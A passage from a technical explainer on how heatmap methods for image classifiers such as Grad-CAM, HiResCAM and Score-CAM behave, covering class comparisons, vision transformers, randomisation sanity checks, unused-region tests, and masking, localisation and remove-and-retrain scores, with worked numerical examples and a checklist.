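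$$\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-right cell, which was blank, is now tied for the strongest. Subtracting 3 from the first channel's weights instead would leave the whole map blank, and the probabilities would again stay the same. Oh and Noh call this sign collapse because evidence for the class turns into evidence against it.

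Training probably keeps the problem smaller than the example suggests. With ordinary gradient descent and the usual softmax loss, the changes to one channel's weights add up to zero across the classes, so training doesn't create a common shift. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks any shift present at the start. The derivation still shows that the logit map depends on this shift, even though the predictions don't.

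To address this, Oh and Noh train a second classification head, with a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, and compute the heatmap from that head. Their confidence scores mostly improved, often by a lot. However, the original head made the prediction, so the new head's map may reflect different reasons from those behind it.

### Comparing two classes

A difference between two logits needs no new head. The weight of channel $k$ for "class $c$ rather than class $d$" is

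$$(w^c_k+\delta)-(w^d_k+\delta) = w^c_k-w^d_k$$

so the shift cancels. In the example, "tiger cat" minus "tabby" has the weights 1 and 0 before and after the change. The second channel disappears from the map because it never helped to tell the two classes apart.

The probability is immune as well, since the shift doesn't affect it. The earlier formula for its gradient can be rewritten as an average of such differences:

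$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p^c\sum_m p^m\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}-\frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

The map compares the target class with all the other classes, weighting each by its probability. This makes the comparison hard to interpret, and the gradient nearly vanishes when $p^c$ is close to 1. The difference of two logits avoids both problems but requires choosing a second class. The runner-up is a natural choice.

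Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, turned this into a method for classes that look alike. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the two species were nearly identical and centred on the body. Finer-CAM uses the target $y^c - \gamma y^d$, which gives the channel weights

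$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^d_k$$

and its map highlighted the wings. It doesn't need a photograph of a grandala, only that class's logit. Subtracting one finished heatmap from the other doesn't work as well, because each has already lost its negative values to the ReLU.

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. At $\gamma = 0$ the method is ordinary Grad-CAM, and larger values confine the map to finer details. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default and average over the three most similar classes. The shift cancels completely only at $\gamma = 1$, so 40 percent of it remains at 0.6.

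The second class can change which region the map highlights. For an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing when the second class was a Patagonian sierra finch, the head when it was a canary, and the back when it was a bananaquit. All three Finer-CAM maps may be right, but readers can't interpret any of them unless the caption names the second class.

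Finer-CAM's measured benefit is modest. Zhang and colleagues masked the top 5 percent of pixels and recorded how much more the classifier's confidence fell for the target class than for its closest rival. On a set of bird photographs, the difference was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. This measure also favours Finer-CAM, because both compare the target class with similar classes.

### Vision transformers have no single feature map

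Choosing a layer is harder in a vision transformer, because several sets of numbers could replace the feature maps. ViT-B/16, a common model, divides a 224 × 224 photograph into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and represents each as a token of 768 numbers. It adds one more token, called CLS, that belongs to no patch. The tokens pass through 12 blocks, and the classifier computes the logits from the CLS token alone.

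To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, a programmer can drop the CLS token, arrange the other 196 tokens in a 14 × 14 grid and treat each token's 768 numbers as channels. The result has the shape Grad-CAM needs, but attention may have mixed content from elsewhere in the image into each token.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, an audit from August 2026, list six places in each block where one could take the numbers:

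- the tokens before attention
- the attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from every other
- the output of each attention head (a block has several, working in parallel)
- the tokens before the block's small fully connected network
- that network's output
- the output of the whole block

The channel weights can come from the CLS token's gradients or from the average over the patch tokens. With 12 blocks, that makes 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 possible maps for one photograph and one class.

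Wall and colleagues computed these maps for a correctly classified photograph of a terrier. Some covered the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. The middle blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last one, so the usual advice for convolutional networks doesn't apply. Once attention in the last block has passed information to the CLS token, the patch tokens have no further effect on the logits, so their gradients are zero from that point on and a map that relies on them is blank.

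### What the audit found

The audit covers 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, out of about 550 candidates. Wall and colleagues sorted them by how they justified doing so:

| Justification | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited only methods for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Explained a transformer version or cited one as their method | 26 |
| Cited a transformer version without saying that they used it | 18 |
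| Cited only the software library pytorch-grad-cam | 17 |
| Cited nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 |

The 26 papers in the second row contain 13 distinct methods of two broad kinds. Some average gradients into channel weights and add up token features, much as Grad-CAM does. Others multiply attention weights by their gradients without computing channel weights. The targets also vary, from class scores to measures of how well an image matches a sentence. One method, CLIP-ES, uses a softmax score across text prompts, so its map depends on which other prompts are in the list.

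The search included only freely accessible papers from a few computer-vision and machine-learning venues. A missing citation doesn't make a heatmap wrong, and a paper that cites only pytorch-grad-cam could still be reproducible if it gave the version and the layer. More seriously, authors with over 100 maps to choose from can pick the one that looks best, even without meaning to. In 135 of the papers, the heatmap was only an illustration, but another 23 built it into a method, where an unstated choice can also affect the results.

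Wall and colleagues ask authors who apply Grad-CAM to a transformer to report which values they used as feature maps, the exact target, how they handled the CLS token, how they combined heads and layers, and how they turned tokens back into a grid. They think citing the original Grad-CAM paper isn't enough, but they don't recommend one version as correct.

### What to state with a published heatmap

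The same principle applies to convolutional networks, where the choices are fewer but still change the picture. To let someone else reproduce a heatmap, its author should state:

- the model and its trained weights, the predicted class and its probability
- the target class, and whether the target was a logit, a probability or a difference (with the second class and $\gamma$)
- the method, the software and its version, and any settings such as the baseline, the colour of hidden regions or the number of search steps
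- the layer by its name in the code, and whether the feature maps come from before or after its ReLU
- for a transformer, the place within the block, the source of the gradients, and the treatment of the CLS token and the attention heads
- the treatment of negative values, the method of enlargement, and the number that divided the map
- whether the author fixed these choices before looking at the maps

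## Testing whether a heatmap reflects what the model uses

A heatmap can have little to do with the model even if its caption is detailed enough for other people to reproduce it. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so researchers test heatmap methods indirectly. They change something that ought to change the map, or they build a network for which they know part of the correct map.

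### Scrambling the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two randomisation tests. In the weight test, a researcher makes a map from a trained network, replaces learned weights with random numbers, and makes the map again for the same image. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. In the label test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network on them. That network can only memorise which label goes with which image, so a map that reflects a real link between images and labels should differ between the two networks.

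Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test in two ways. In the first, they scrambled the top layer, then the top two, and so on until they had scrambled every layer, making a new map at each stage. In the second, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the others intact. For photographs, they used Inception v3 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and scrambled it in 17 stages. They also used two small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. For the label test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks reproduced those labels for more than 95 percent of the training images. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing.

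They compared maps using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels from least to most important. They computed it once with the signs of the values and once without. For photographs, they added two measures of visual similarity, one based on the directions of edges and the other, SSIM, based on comparing small windows of the two maps.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomized. For example, in a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map looked virtually the same after all the weights were randomized.

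Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that finds sharp transitions in an image without a model or training. They use a small network to show how edges can get into a map. It applies one random three-by-three filter across the image, passes each result through a ReLU and sums the outputs. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area, the same ones are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, which changes the gradient, and the edge appears in the map even though the filter is random.

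Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird stayed recognisable through several stages of scrambling, and the rank correlation ignoring signs stayed high. The correlation including signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which copies the photograph into the map. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, left this multiplication out of Integrated Gradients, the SSIM between the original and scrambled maps fell to about half. They recommend making maps with and without the multiplication to see how much of the map comes from the image itself.

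Grad-CAM's pass doesn't hold on every measure. Its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed. The formula for SSIM suggests why. It multiplies two factors for each window. The first compares the averages of the two maps, and the second compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+C}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+C}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ is the covariance of the two maps within the window, $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance of each, and $C$ is a small constant. An enlarged Grad-CAM map is so smooth that its values barely vary within a 5×5-pixel window. $C$ then dominates the second factor, which is close to 1 even if the two maps peak in different places.

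### Why passing is a low bar

SSIM has the opposite problem with noise. If two maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero, so the second factor is close to zero and SSIM is too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that a map of random, uncorrelated values therefore gets close to the best possible score in the weight test. Adebayo and colleagues had measured an average SSIM of 0.0003 between gradient maps and random noise. A program that ignored the network and drew new random noise every time would pass the test easily. Gradient maps are noisy too, so noise may account for part of their good result.

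Binder and colleagues also object that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to remain influential after scrambling. Suppose a neuron with random weights has two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3 percent of the time.

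They saw both effects in VGG-16 when they scrambled everything above the twelfth layer. Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units in each layer, still marked a face, a hat and the outline of a fish, and left water and grass blank. In ResNet-34, scrambling one convolutional layer near the top barely changed the logits because the network has connections that carry activations around that layer, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

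This led Binder and colleagues to recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling the weights changes a map at all, not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Guided Backpropagation, for example, did worse than plain gradients in their weight-scrambling test but better at picking out patches whose blurring lowered the class probability. The second result doesn't fully vindicate Guided Backpropagation, since a map of edges might do well in the blurring test simply because classifiers often rely on the edges of the main object.

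Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images biased the original tests. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and two similar maps could both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network would differ from that for a random one. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the object from the espresso's group of classes. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. It also passed a test in which the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

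These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, although Yona and Greenfeld support them mainly with example maps. But on an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, you still can't tell from a Guided Backpropagation map whether the network learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tried passed it.

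Failing the test can still reveal a real fault in a heatmap method. Score-CAM appeared after the original tests, but we can predict from its formula how the version that applies a softmax across channels to class probabilities would do. Scrambling only the layers above the feature maps leaves those maps unchanged, and no channel weight can be more than 2.72 times another. The heatmap would change little because it stays close to a plain average of the feature maps.

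*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) also advises several random runs, since two maps can be similar by accident. The 2 by 2 network from the Grad-CAM example shows why a pass isn't sufficient. Its channel weights are 0.5 and −0.25. If scrambling the head happens to swap them, the Grad-CAM map changes completely:

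$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM passes, but the original map was wrong all along. It put heat in the bottom row, which the head doesn't use.

### Heat in regions the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for the same error in a realistic network. They trained a network much like VGG-16, but with the weights connecting the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of cells to the first fully connected layer fixed at zero. The cells above still draw on windows that extend downwards, so only the bottom 54 pixel rows, 24 percent of the photograph, can't affect the output. The network classified 66.5 percent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the same design without the zeroed weights.

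They tested the heatmap methods on two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. For the first set they joined two photographs. For the second they had an image generator draw one animal on top of another and cropped the results. They then measured how much of each map's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values, lay in the strip:

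| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

The correct score is zero. Because of the square root, a map with the same value everywhere would score 49 percent, so Grad-CAM put much less heat in the strip than an even spread would. Eigen-CAM put slightly more there than an even spread would, which makes sense for a method that never uses the layers after the feature maps. Enlarging the maps can't explain the heat in the strip, because it can spread values from the lowest row of cells that the network uses only down to about pixel row 88, and the strip begins at row 171.

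These errors would be hard to notice, because someone who saw heat on both animals would probably conclude that the network had recognised both, when it could have used only the upper one.

In the 2 by 2 network, Grad-CAM multiplies every cell in the first channel by the channel's average weight of 0.5, so the bottom-left cell gets half the peak value even though the head does not use the bottom row. HiResCAM gives that cell zero because it uses each cell's own gradient. Raising the bottom-left activation from 2 to 20 would not change the logit, but it would raise Grad-CAM's value for that cell to 10, making it the new peak.

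Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer with no access to the bottom half of the pooled maps. Its other weights are random. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at a position, even in the unseen half, is above a positive bound. This bound is higher for brighter patches of the image and for networks with more filters. Grad-CAM therefore tends to highlight any part of the image that has some content, whether or not the network can use it.

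The experiment with the trained network is a stronger reason for concern than the theorem. In the theorem's random network, the weighted sum at any position is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average has to be positive. The theorem adds a lower bound on this average, but it doesn't cover trained networks or heads with several layers.

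That experiment shows that Grad-CAM can make this error, but not how often it happens in ordinary networks, which have no such mask. In networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, as most ResNets do, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer, so the error can't arise there.

HiResCAM has its own fault in the masked network. It left the bottom 61 percent of the image blank, although only the pixels in 24 percent are unable to affect the logit. Pixels in the other 37 percent can affect it through the windows of the cells above them. The heatmap was correct for the cells, but a reader would wrongly conclude that everything under the blank area was irrelevant. The guarantee that Draelos and Carin prove for HiResCAM has the same limit, because it covers only the cells of the last feature maps, not the pixels beneath them.

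On ordinary photographs, HiResCAM maps are often tighter than Grad-CAM maps, but Draelos and Carin also show a photograph where the HiResCAM map is broader. The Grad-CAM map suggested that the network had recognised "potted plant" from the plant alone, while the HiResCAM map also marked other parts of the scene. A Grad-CAM map confined to the named object can therefore hide a network's use of the background.

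### Maps for two classes that coincide

A map can depend on the weights and avoid unused cells but still be nearly the same for every class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested for this in *CASE*, using the two classes that a network scored highest for an image. They made a map for each class and measured what share of the top 5 percent of pixels the two maps had in common. A method passed if its typical overlap was significantly below 50 percent, which is lenient because two random selections of that size would share only about 5 percent of their pixels.

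They sampled 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of four networks and kept those that the network classified correctly. The table shows which methods passed:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| Ablation-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| LayerCAM | yes | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Score-CAM | yes | yes | yes | no |

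The five methods passed in 10 of 20 cases, and Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet. For Grad-CAM on ResNet and VGG, the test statistic was so far in the opposite direction from a pass that the two maps must usually have shared more than half of their strongest pixels. Because the test concerns the median, the results don't show what fraction of photographs had nearly identical maps.

The DenseNet column is probably too favourable. Williamson and colleagues took the maps from the network's last convolution and attributed the good results to its sparse activity, with fewer than 20 active channels per class. But in the standard DenseNet-201, this convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so the maps leave out nearly everything the classifier uses. When they instead used the layer just before the final pooling, which has all the channels, only Score-CAM of the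 five methods still passed. Counting those results instead would reduce the total to 6 of 20.

The second-highest class is often similar to the first, such as another breed of terrier, and the same head and fur may raise both logits. Two faithful maps would then coincide, so overlap isn't always a fault. But a map that fails the test can't explain why the network chose one class over the other. In some of Score-CAM's example images, the explanation was also missing altogether, and a blank map could pass the test because it overlaps with nothing.

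Williamson and colleagues propose their own method, also called CASE, which passed on all four networks. It takes the gradient $g$ of the target class and removes the part that points in the same direction as $h$, the average gradient of the three classes with which the network most often confuses the target:

$$g_{\text{CASE}} = g - \lambda h, \qquad \lambda = \frac{g\cdot h}{h\cdot h}$$

This design makes overlap unlikely, so the test favours it even when its maps are wrong. In the earlier example with average pooling, the two channels have weights of 2 and −1 for "tiger cat" and 1 and −1 for "tabby". With "tabby" as the only comparison class, the formula subtracts 1.5 times its weights and leaves 0.5 and 0.5. The second channel counts equally against both classes, but CASE treats it as evidence for "tiger cat". The map for "tabby" gets weights of −0.2 and −0.4 and is blank, so the two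 maps don't overlap and would pass the test. The plain difference between the two logits avoids this error because it drops the second channel.

### A map for a class the network rejected

A related problem is that a Grad-CAM map can highlight an object even when the model assigns its class almost no probability. VGG-16 classed the altered dog-and-cat photograph as "airliner" with a probability of 0.9999 and gave "tiger cat" only about $6.5\times10^{-17}$, but the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat.

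Selvaraju and colleagues call this robustness, and the map may even be faithful to the tiger-cat logit. The two probabilities imply that the airliner logit was about 37 points higher than the tiger-cat logit. We can't tell from them how much of that gap came from a rise in the airliner logit and how much from a fall in the tiger-cat logit, so the cat may have contributed nearly as much to the tiger-cat logit as before.

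But the map did not show that the network's decision had changed completely. A map for "airliner", or for "airliner" minus "tiger cat", would address the decision more directly.

### Equally accurate networks with different maps

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) examined heatmaps for networks used in a factory task. The networks sorted maps of the defective chips on silicon wafers into eight defect patterns and a class for maps without a pattern. Two of the networks, a ResNet-18 with an added attention module and a DenseNet-121, performed equally well, with an average accuracy of about 90 percent across the nine classes.

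The ResNet's and DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps rarely highlighted even the same quarter of the wafer. The ResNet's maps had nearly the same hot patch in the upper left for every class, while the DenseNet's usually had one in the lower left or lower right. Neither model's maps followed the defects, as the rank correlation between heat and defective chips was only 0.04 for the ResNet and 0.02 for the DenseNet.

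Two networks can reach the same accuracy using different evidence, so disagreement between their maps doesn't by itself prove that either map is wrong. A bigger concern is that the highlighted patches hardly moved from one wafer to the next. On a wafer with a defect in the centre, the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map was hottest in the lower-left corner, but covering parts of the wafer one at a time showed that the network was sensitive to the centre. In masking tests, Grad-CAM's ranking of the pixels did no better than a random ranking.

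Jia and colleagues checked that the gradients weren't zero and that the code started from the logit. They attribute the result to Grad-CAM's indirect reconstruction of what the network used. The size of the grid may be a simpler explanation. In their standard forms, both networks shrink an image 32-fold in width and height, so a wafer map of 64 by 64 pixels would become a grid of 2 by 2 cells. A defect in the centre lies where all four cells meet, so no single cell can mark it. Each cell's window would also be wider than the wafer map, so the upper-left cell could respond to a defect anywhere.

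If that is the cause, the ResNet's map could show exactly how much each cell added to the logit and still be useless for locating the defect. Reweighting the same four cells could not give a finer location, so the remedy would be a larger input image or a network that shrinks the image less.

### The checks in order

The checks that take the least effort come first, and a clear failure usually makes the later ones unnecessary. Someone who receives a heatmap but has no access to the model can still ask whoever made the heatmap for the results of the first three checks.

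1. **Grid and scores.** Find out how many cells the map had before enlargement, and compare the target class with the predicted class and its probability. With only a handful of cells, the map can't locate anything small.
2. **Other images.** Make maps for about 20 images in which the object or defect is in different places. If the heat stays in one place, it doesn't show where the evidence is.
3. **Another class.** Make a map for the runner-up class in the same image. If the strongest 5 percent of pixels mostly coincide, use the difference between the two logits to explain the choice between the classes.
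4. **Random weights.** Scramble the network from the top layer down, with several random runs, and compare the maps by eye and by rank correlation with their signs. Reject the map if it survives in a fully scrambled network on this kind of image. A pass only means that it is worth continuing. The label test requires training another network, so it makes more sense for people who develop methods than for those who use them.
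5. **Unused cells.** Skip this check if only average pooling and one linear layer follow the chosen layer. Otherwise, set the head's weights for part of the grid to zero and make the map again. Any heat in those cells is an error, and the network doesn't need retraining because its accuracy is irrelevant here. A HiResCAM map of the original network then shows whether the error is likely to matter for the image in question.
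6. **Another network.** Train the same design again from a different random start, or use another network of similar accuracy. If the maps disagree, present the heatmap as a description of one network and not of what identifies the object or defect in general.
7. **Changed pixels.** Cover or blur the highlighted region, run the original network again, and compare the drop in the score with the drop from covering an equally large region elsewhere.

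## Scoring heatmaps by masking and by object location

A single heatmap can be tested by covering the region it highlights and running the network again. Researchers compare heatmap methods by averaging the results of tests like this over hundreds or thousands of photographs. Masking scores aim to measure faithfulness, while location scores compare each map with a box or outline people have drawn around the object.

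### How the scores work on one photograph

Suppose a cat fills the left half of a photograph, and a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.80. The heatmap has four cells:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.1\\0.6&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores together with RISE. Deletion blanks out the pixels from hottest to coolest and records the class probability after each step. Here the order is top left, bottom left, bottom right, top right, and the probabilities might be 0.80, 0.30, 0.10, 0 and 0. The score is the area under this curve:

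$$0.25\left(\tfrac{0.80}{2}+0.30+0.10+0+\tfrac{0}{2}\right)=0.20$$

A low area is good because it means the probability dropped sharply as soon as the hottest pixels were removed. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a high area is good. With probabilities of 0, 0.50, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80, the area is 0.65. The probability can exceed its original 0.80 along the way if the pixels still missing had lowered it in the full photograph.

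Average Drop and Average Increase use a single masked version of each photograph. The researcher multiplies the photograph by its heatmap, which darkens the cool regions, and runs the network again. If $Y_i$ is the original probability for photograph $i$ and $O_i$ the new one, then over $N$ photographs

$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i},\qquad \text{Average Increase}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i\mathbf{1}[O_i>Y_i]$$

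If masking lowers the cat photograph's probability from 0.80 to 0.60, its drop is 25 percent. A second photograph whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.70 has a drop of zero. Across both photographs, Average Drop is 12.5 percent and Average Increase is 50 percent.

The pointing game checks whether the hottest point lies inside the box around the object. It does here, so the photograph counts as a hit. The energy version measures the share of the total heat inside the box, which here is 1.6 out of 2.0, or 80 percent.

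### Score-CAM's results

Wang and colleagues used VGG-16 and photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They computed the masking scores on 2,000 photographs and blanked half of the pixels in each one for Average Drop and Average Increase. For the energy score, they used 500 photographs that each had one bounding box and an object filling no more than half of the image.

| Score | Better if | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
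|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop | lower | 47.8% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Average Increase | higher | 19.6% | 18.9% | 30.6% |
| Deletion | lower | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.386 |
| Energy inside the box | higher | 48.1% | 49.3% | 63.7% |

Score-CAM had the best result on all five scores, but the four masking scores favour it because it computes its channel weights in nearly the same way. Average Drop multiplies the photograph by the finished heatmap and records the class score, as Score-CAM does with each feature map. Compared with Grad-CAM, Score-CAM's Average Drop is a third lower, its deletion score is 13 percent lower, and its insertion score is 8 percent higher. The largest gain is on the score that most resembles the method, although the scores' scales differ too much for this to prove anything.

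Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM was much smaller in a test without masking. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested both methods on a network that could not use the bottom of the image, and Score-CAM put only slightly less heat there than Grad-CAM did.

Deletion and insertion can also give better scores to different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) scored one masking method at several grid sizes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. As the grid became finer, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but insertion got worse, from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper treats deletion as the better measure because it starts from the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image, which is very unlike the images the network was trained on. A coarse map may do well on insertion because it restores a recognisable piece of the object early.

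The energy score has different weaknesses. A map with the same value everywhere gets a score equal to the box's share of the image, so scores from different sets of photographs aren't comparable. Adding a constant to a map also changes the score, even though the order of the cells stays the same. If every cell in the cat example rises by 0.5, the energy inside the box falls from 80 to 65 percent. RISE gives irrelevant pixels positive values, which may explain why it scored 36.3 percent in the same comparison, below even plain gradients at 41.3 percent.

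Selvaraju and colleagues corrected for box size when they tested Grad-CAM on an image-captioning network. They divided the average heat inside the box by the average heat outside it. A uniform map would score 1, and Grad-CAM scored 3.27.

### Grad-CAM's results

Selvaraju and colleagues scored the boxes from their heatmaps by the rules of the ImageNet localisation contest. An answer counts as correct only if the class is right and the box overlaps enough with the one people drew. The last column below is the share of fully correct answers divided by the share of correctly classified photographs.

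| Map | Localisation error | Classification error | Box right when the class is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 30.38% | 62% |
| CAM, on a rebuilt VGG-16 | 57.20% | 33.40% | 64% |
| Pixel gradients | 61.12% | 30.38% | 56% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 30.38% | 42% |

The method c-MWP passes the class score back through the network as probabilities. With one guess per photograph, Grad-CAM had the lowest localisation error, but it led CAM because CAM needed a rebuilt network that made more classification errors. When the predicted class was right, CAM's boxes were slightly better than Grad-CAM's. With five guesses, CAM's localisation error was 45.14 percent and Grad-CAM's was 46.41 percent.

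To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with occlusion maps. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods. That may be true of this comparison, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. Guided Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, at 0.261, although it fails randomisation tests. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.60 for the network that answers questions about photographs.

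### A good location score can hide a bad reason

When a classifier relies on a shortcut, as the earlier ones did on chest drains, a faithful map can get a lower location score than one that hides the shortcut. If a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map marks the snow and scores poorly. Eshghi and colleagues describe the same problem with birds on branches and ducks on water, where the object and its surroundings nearly always appear together.

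Wang and colleagues found that Score-CAM could locate objects well even when the network classified badly, though they don't present this as a problem. They show a heatmap from a VGG-16 with 22.0 percent accuracy next to one made after further training had raised the network's accuracy to 90.1 percent. The second map is more focused, but both highlight the object. Even a plain sum of the feature maps tends to be high over the main object, so a heatmap can highlight it even if the classifier contributes little.

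Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, so a fixed patch in the middle of every image would often score a hit in the pointing game without using the network. Such a patch is a useful baseline for any location score.

### Retraining after removal

The score may drop after masking because the hidden pixels mattered, or because the masked image is unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53 percent, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

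Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore works as follows:

1. Train a network and make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the hottest 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

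A good method should make accuracy fall faster than removing pixels at random. After removal of 90 percent of the pixels, the new networks had these accuracies on ImageNet:

| Pixels removed first | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edges, found by a simple filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
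| VarGrad | 10.41% |

By this measure, three popular methods did worse than chance. SmoothGrad didn't help, and often did worse than the single gradient map it was meant to improve. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them over noisy copies, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. Squaring a single map gave only a small gain. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, but left the explanation to future research.

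They did not test any CAM method. In two smaller studies on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM did well. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found it among the three best methods. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), it slightly outperformed the paper's own method. The paper suggests that the smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps may explain the difference, which nearly disappeared when the maps from its own method were smoothed too.

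A more basic limitation is that ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. In the wolf example, a faithful map highlights the snow, so ROAR removes it. The new network can then learn to recognise the wolf itself, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can keep accuracy from falling, but they argue that a fall is still good evidence that the original network used the removed pixels.

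### Why blurry maps score well

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) challenge that argument in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring a finished heatmap cannot add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. So if ROAR measured how much information a map contains about the network, blurring shouldn't improve the score. They tested this with nine kinds of map, three image datasets and three removal rates, and blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

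A small example from their proof shows how this can happen. The images have two pixels, and the first alone determines the label. The map marks the first pixel for some networks and the second for others. Replacing every map with one that always marks the first pixel makes ROAR always remove the informative pixel, so accuracy falls to chance. The score improves, even though the map is now the same for every network and so carries no information about any of them.

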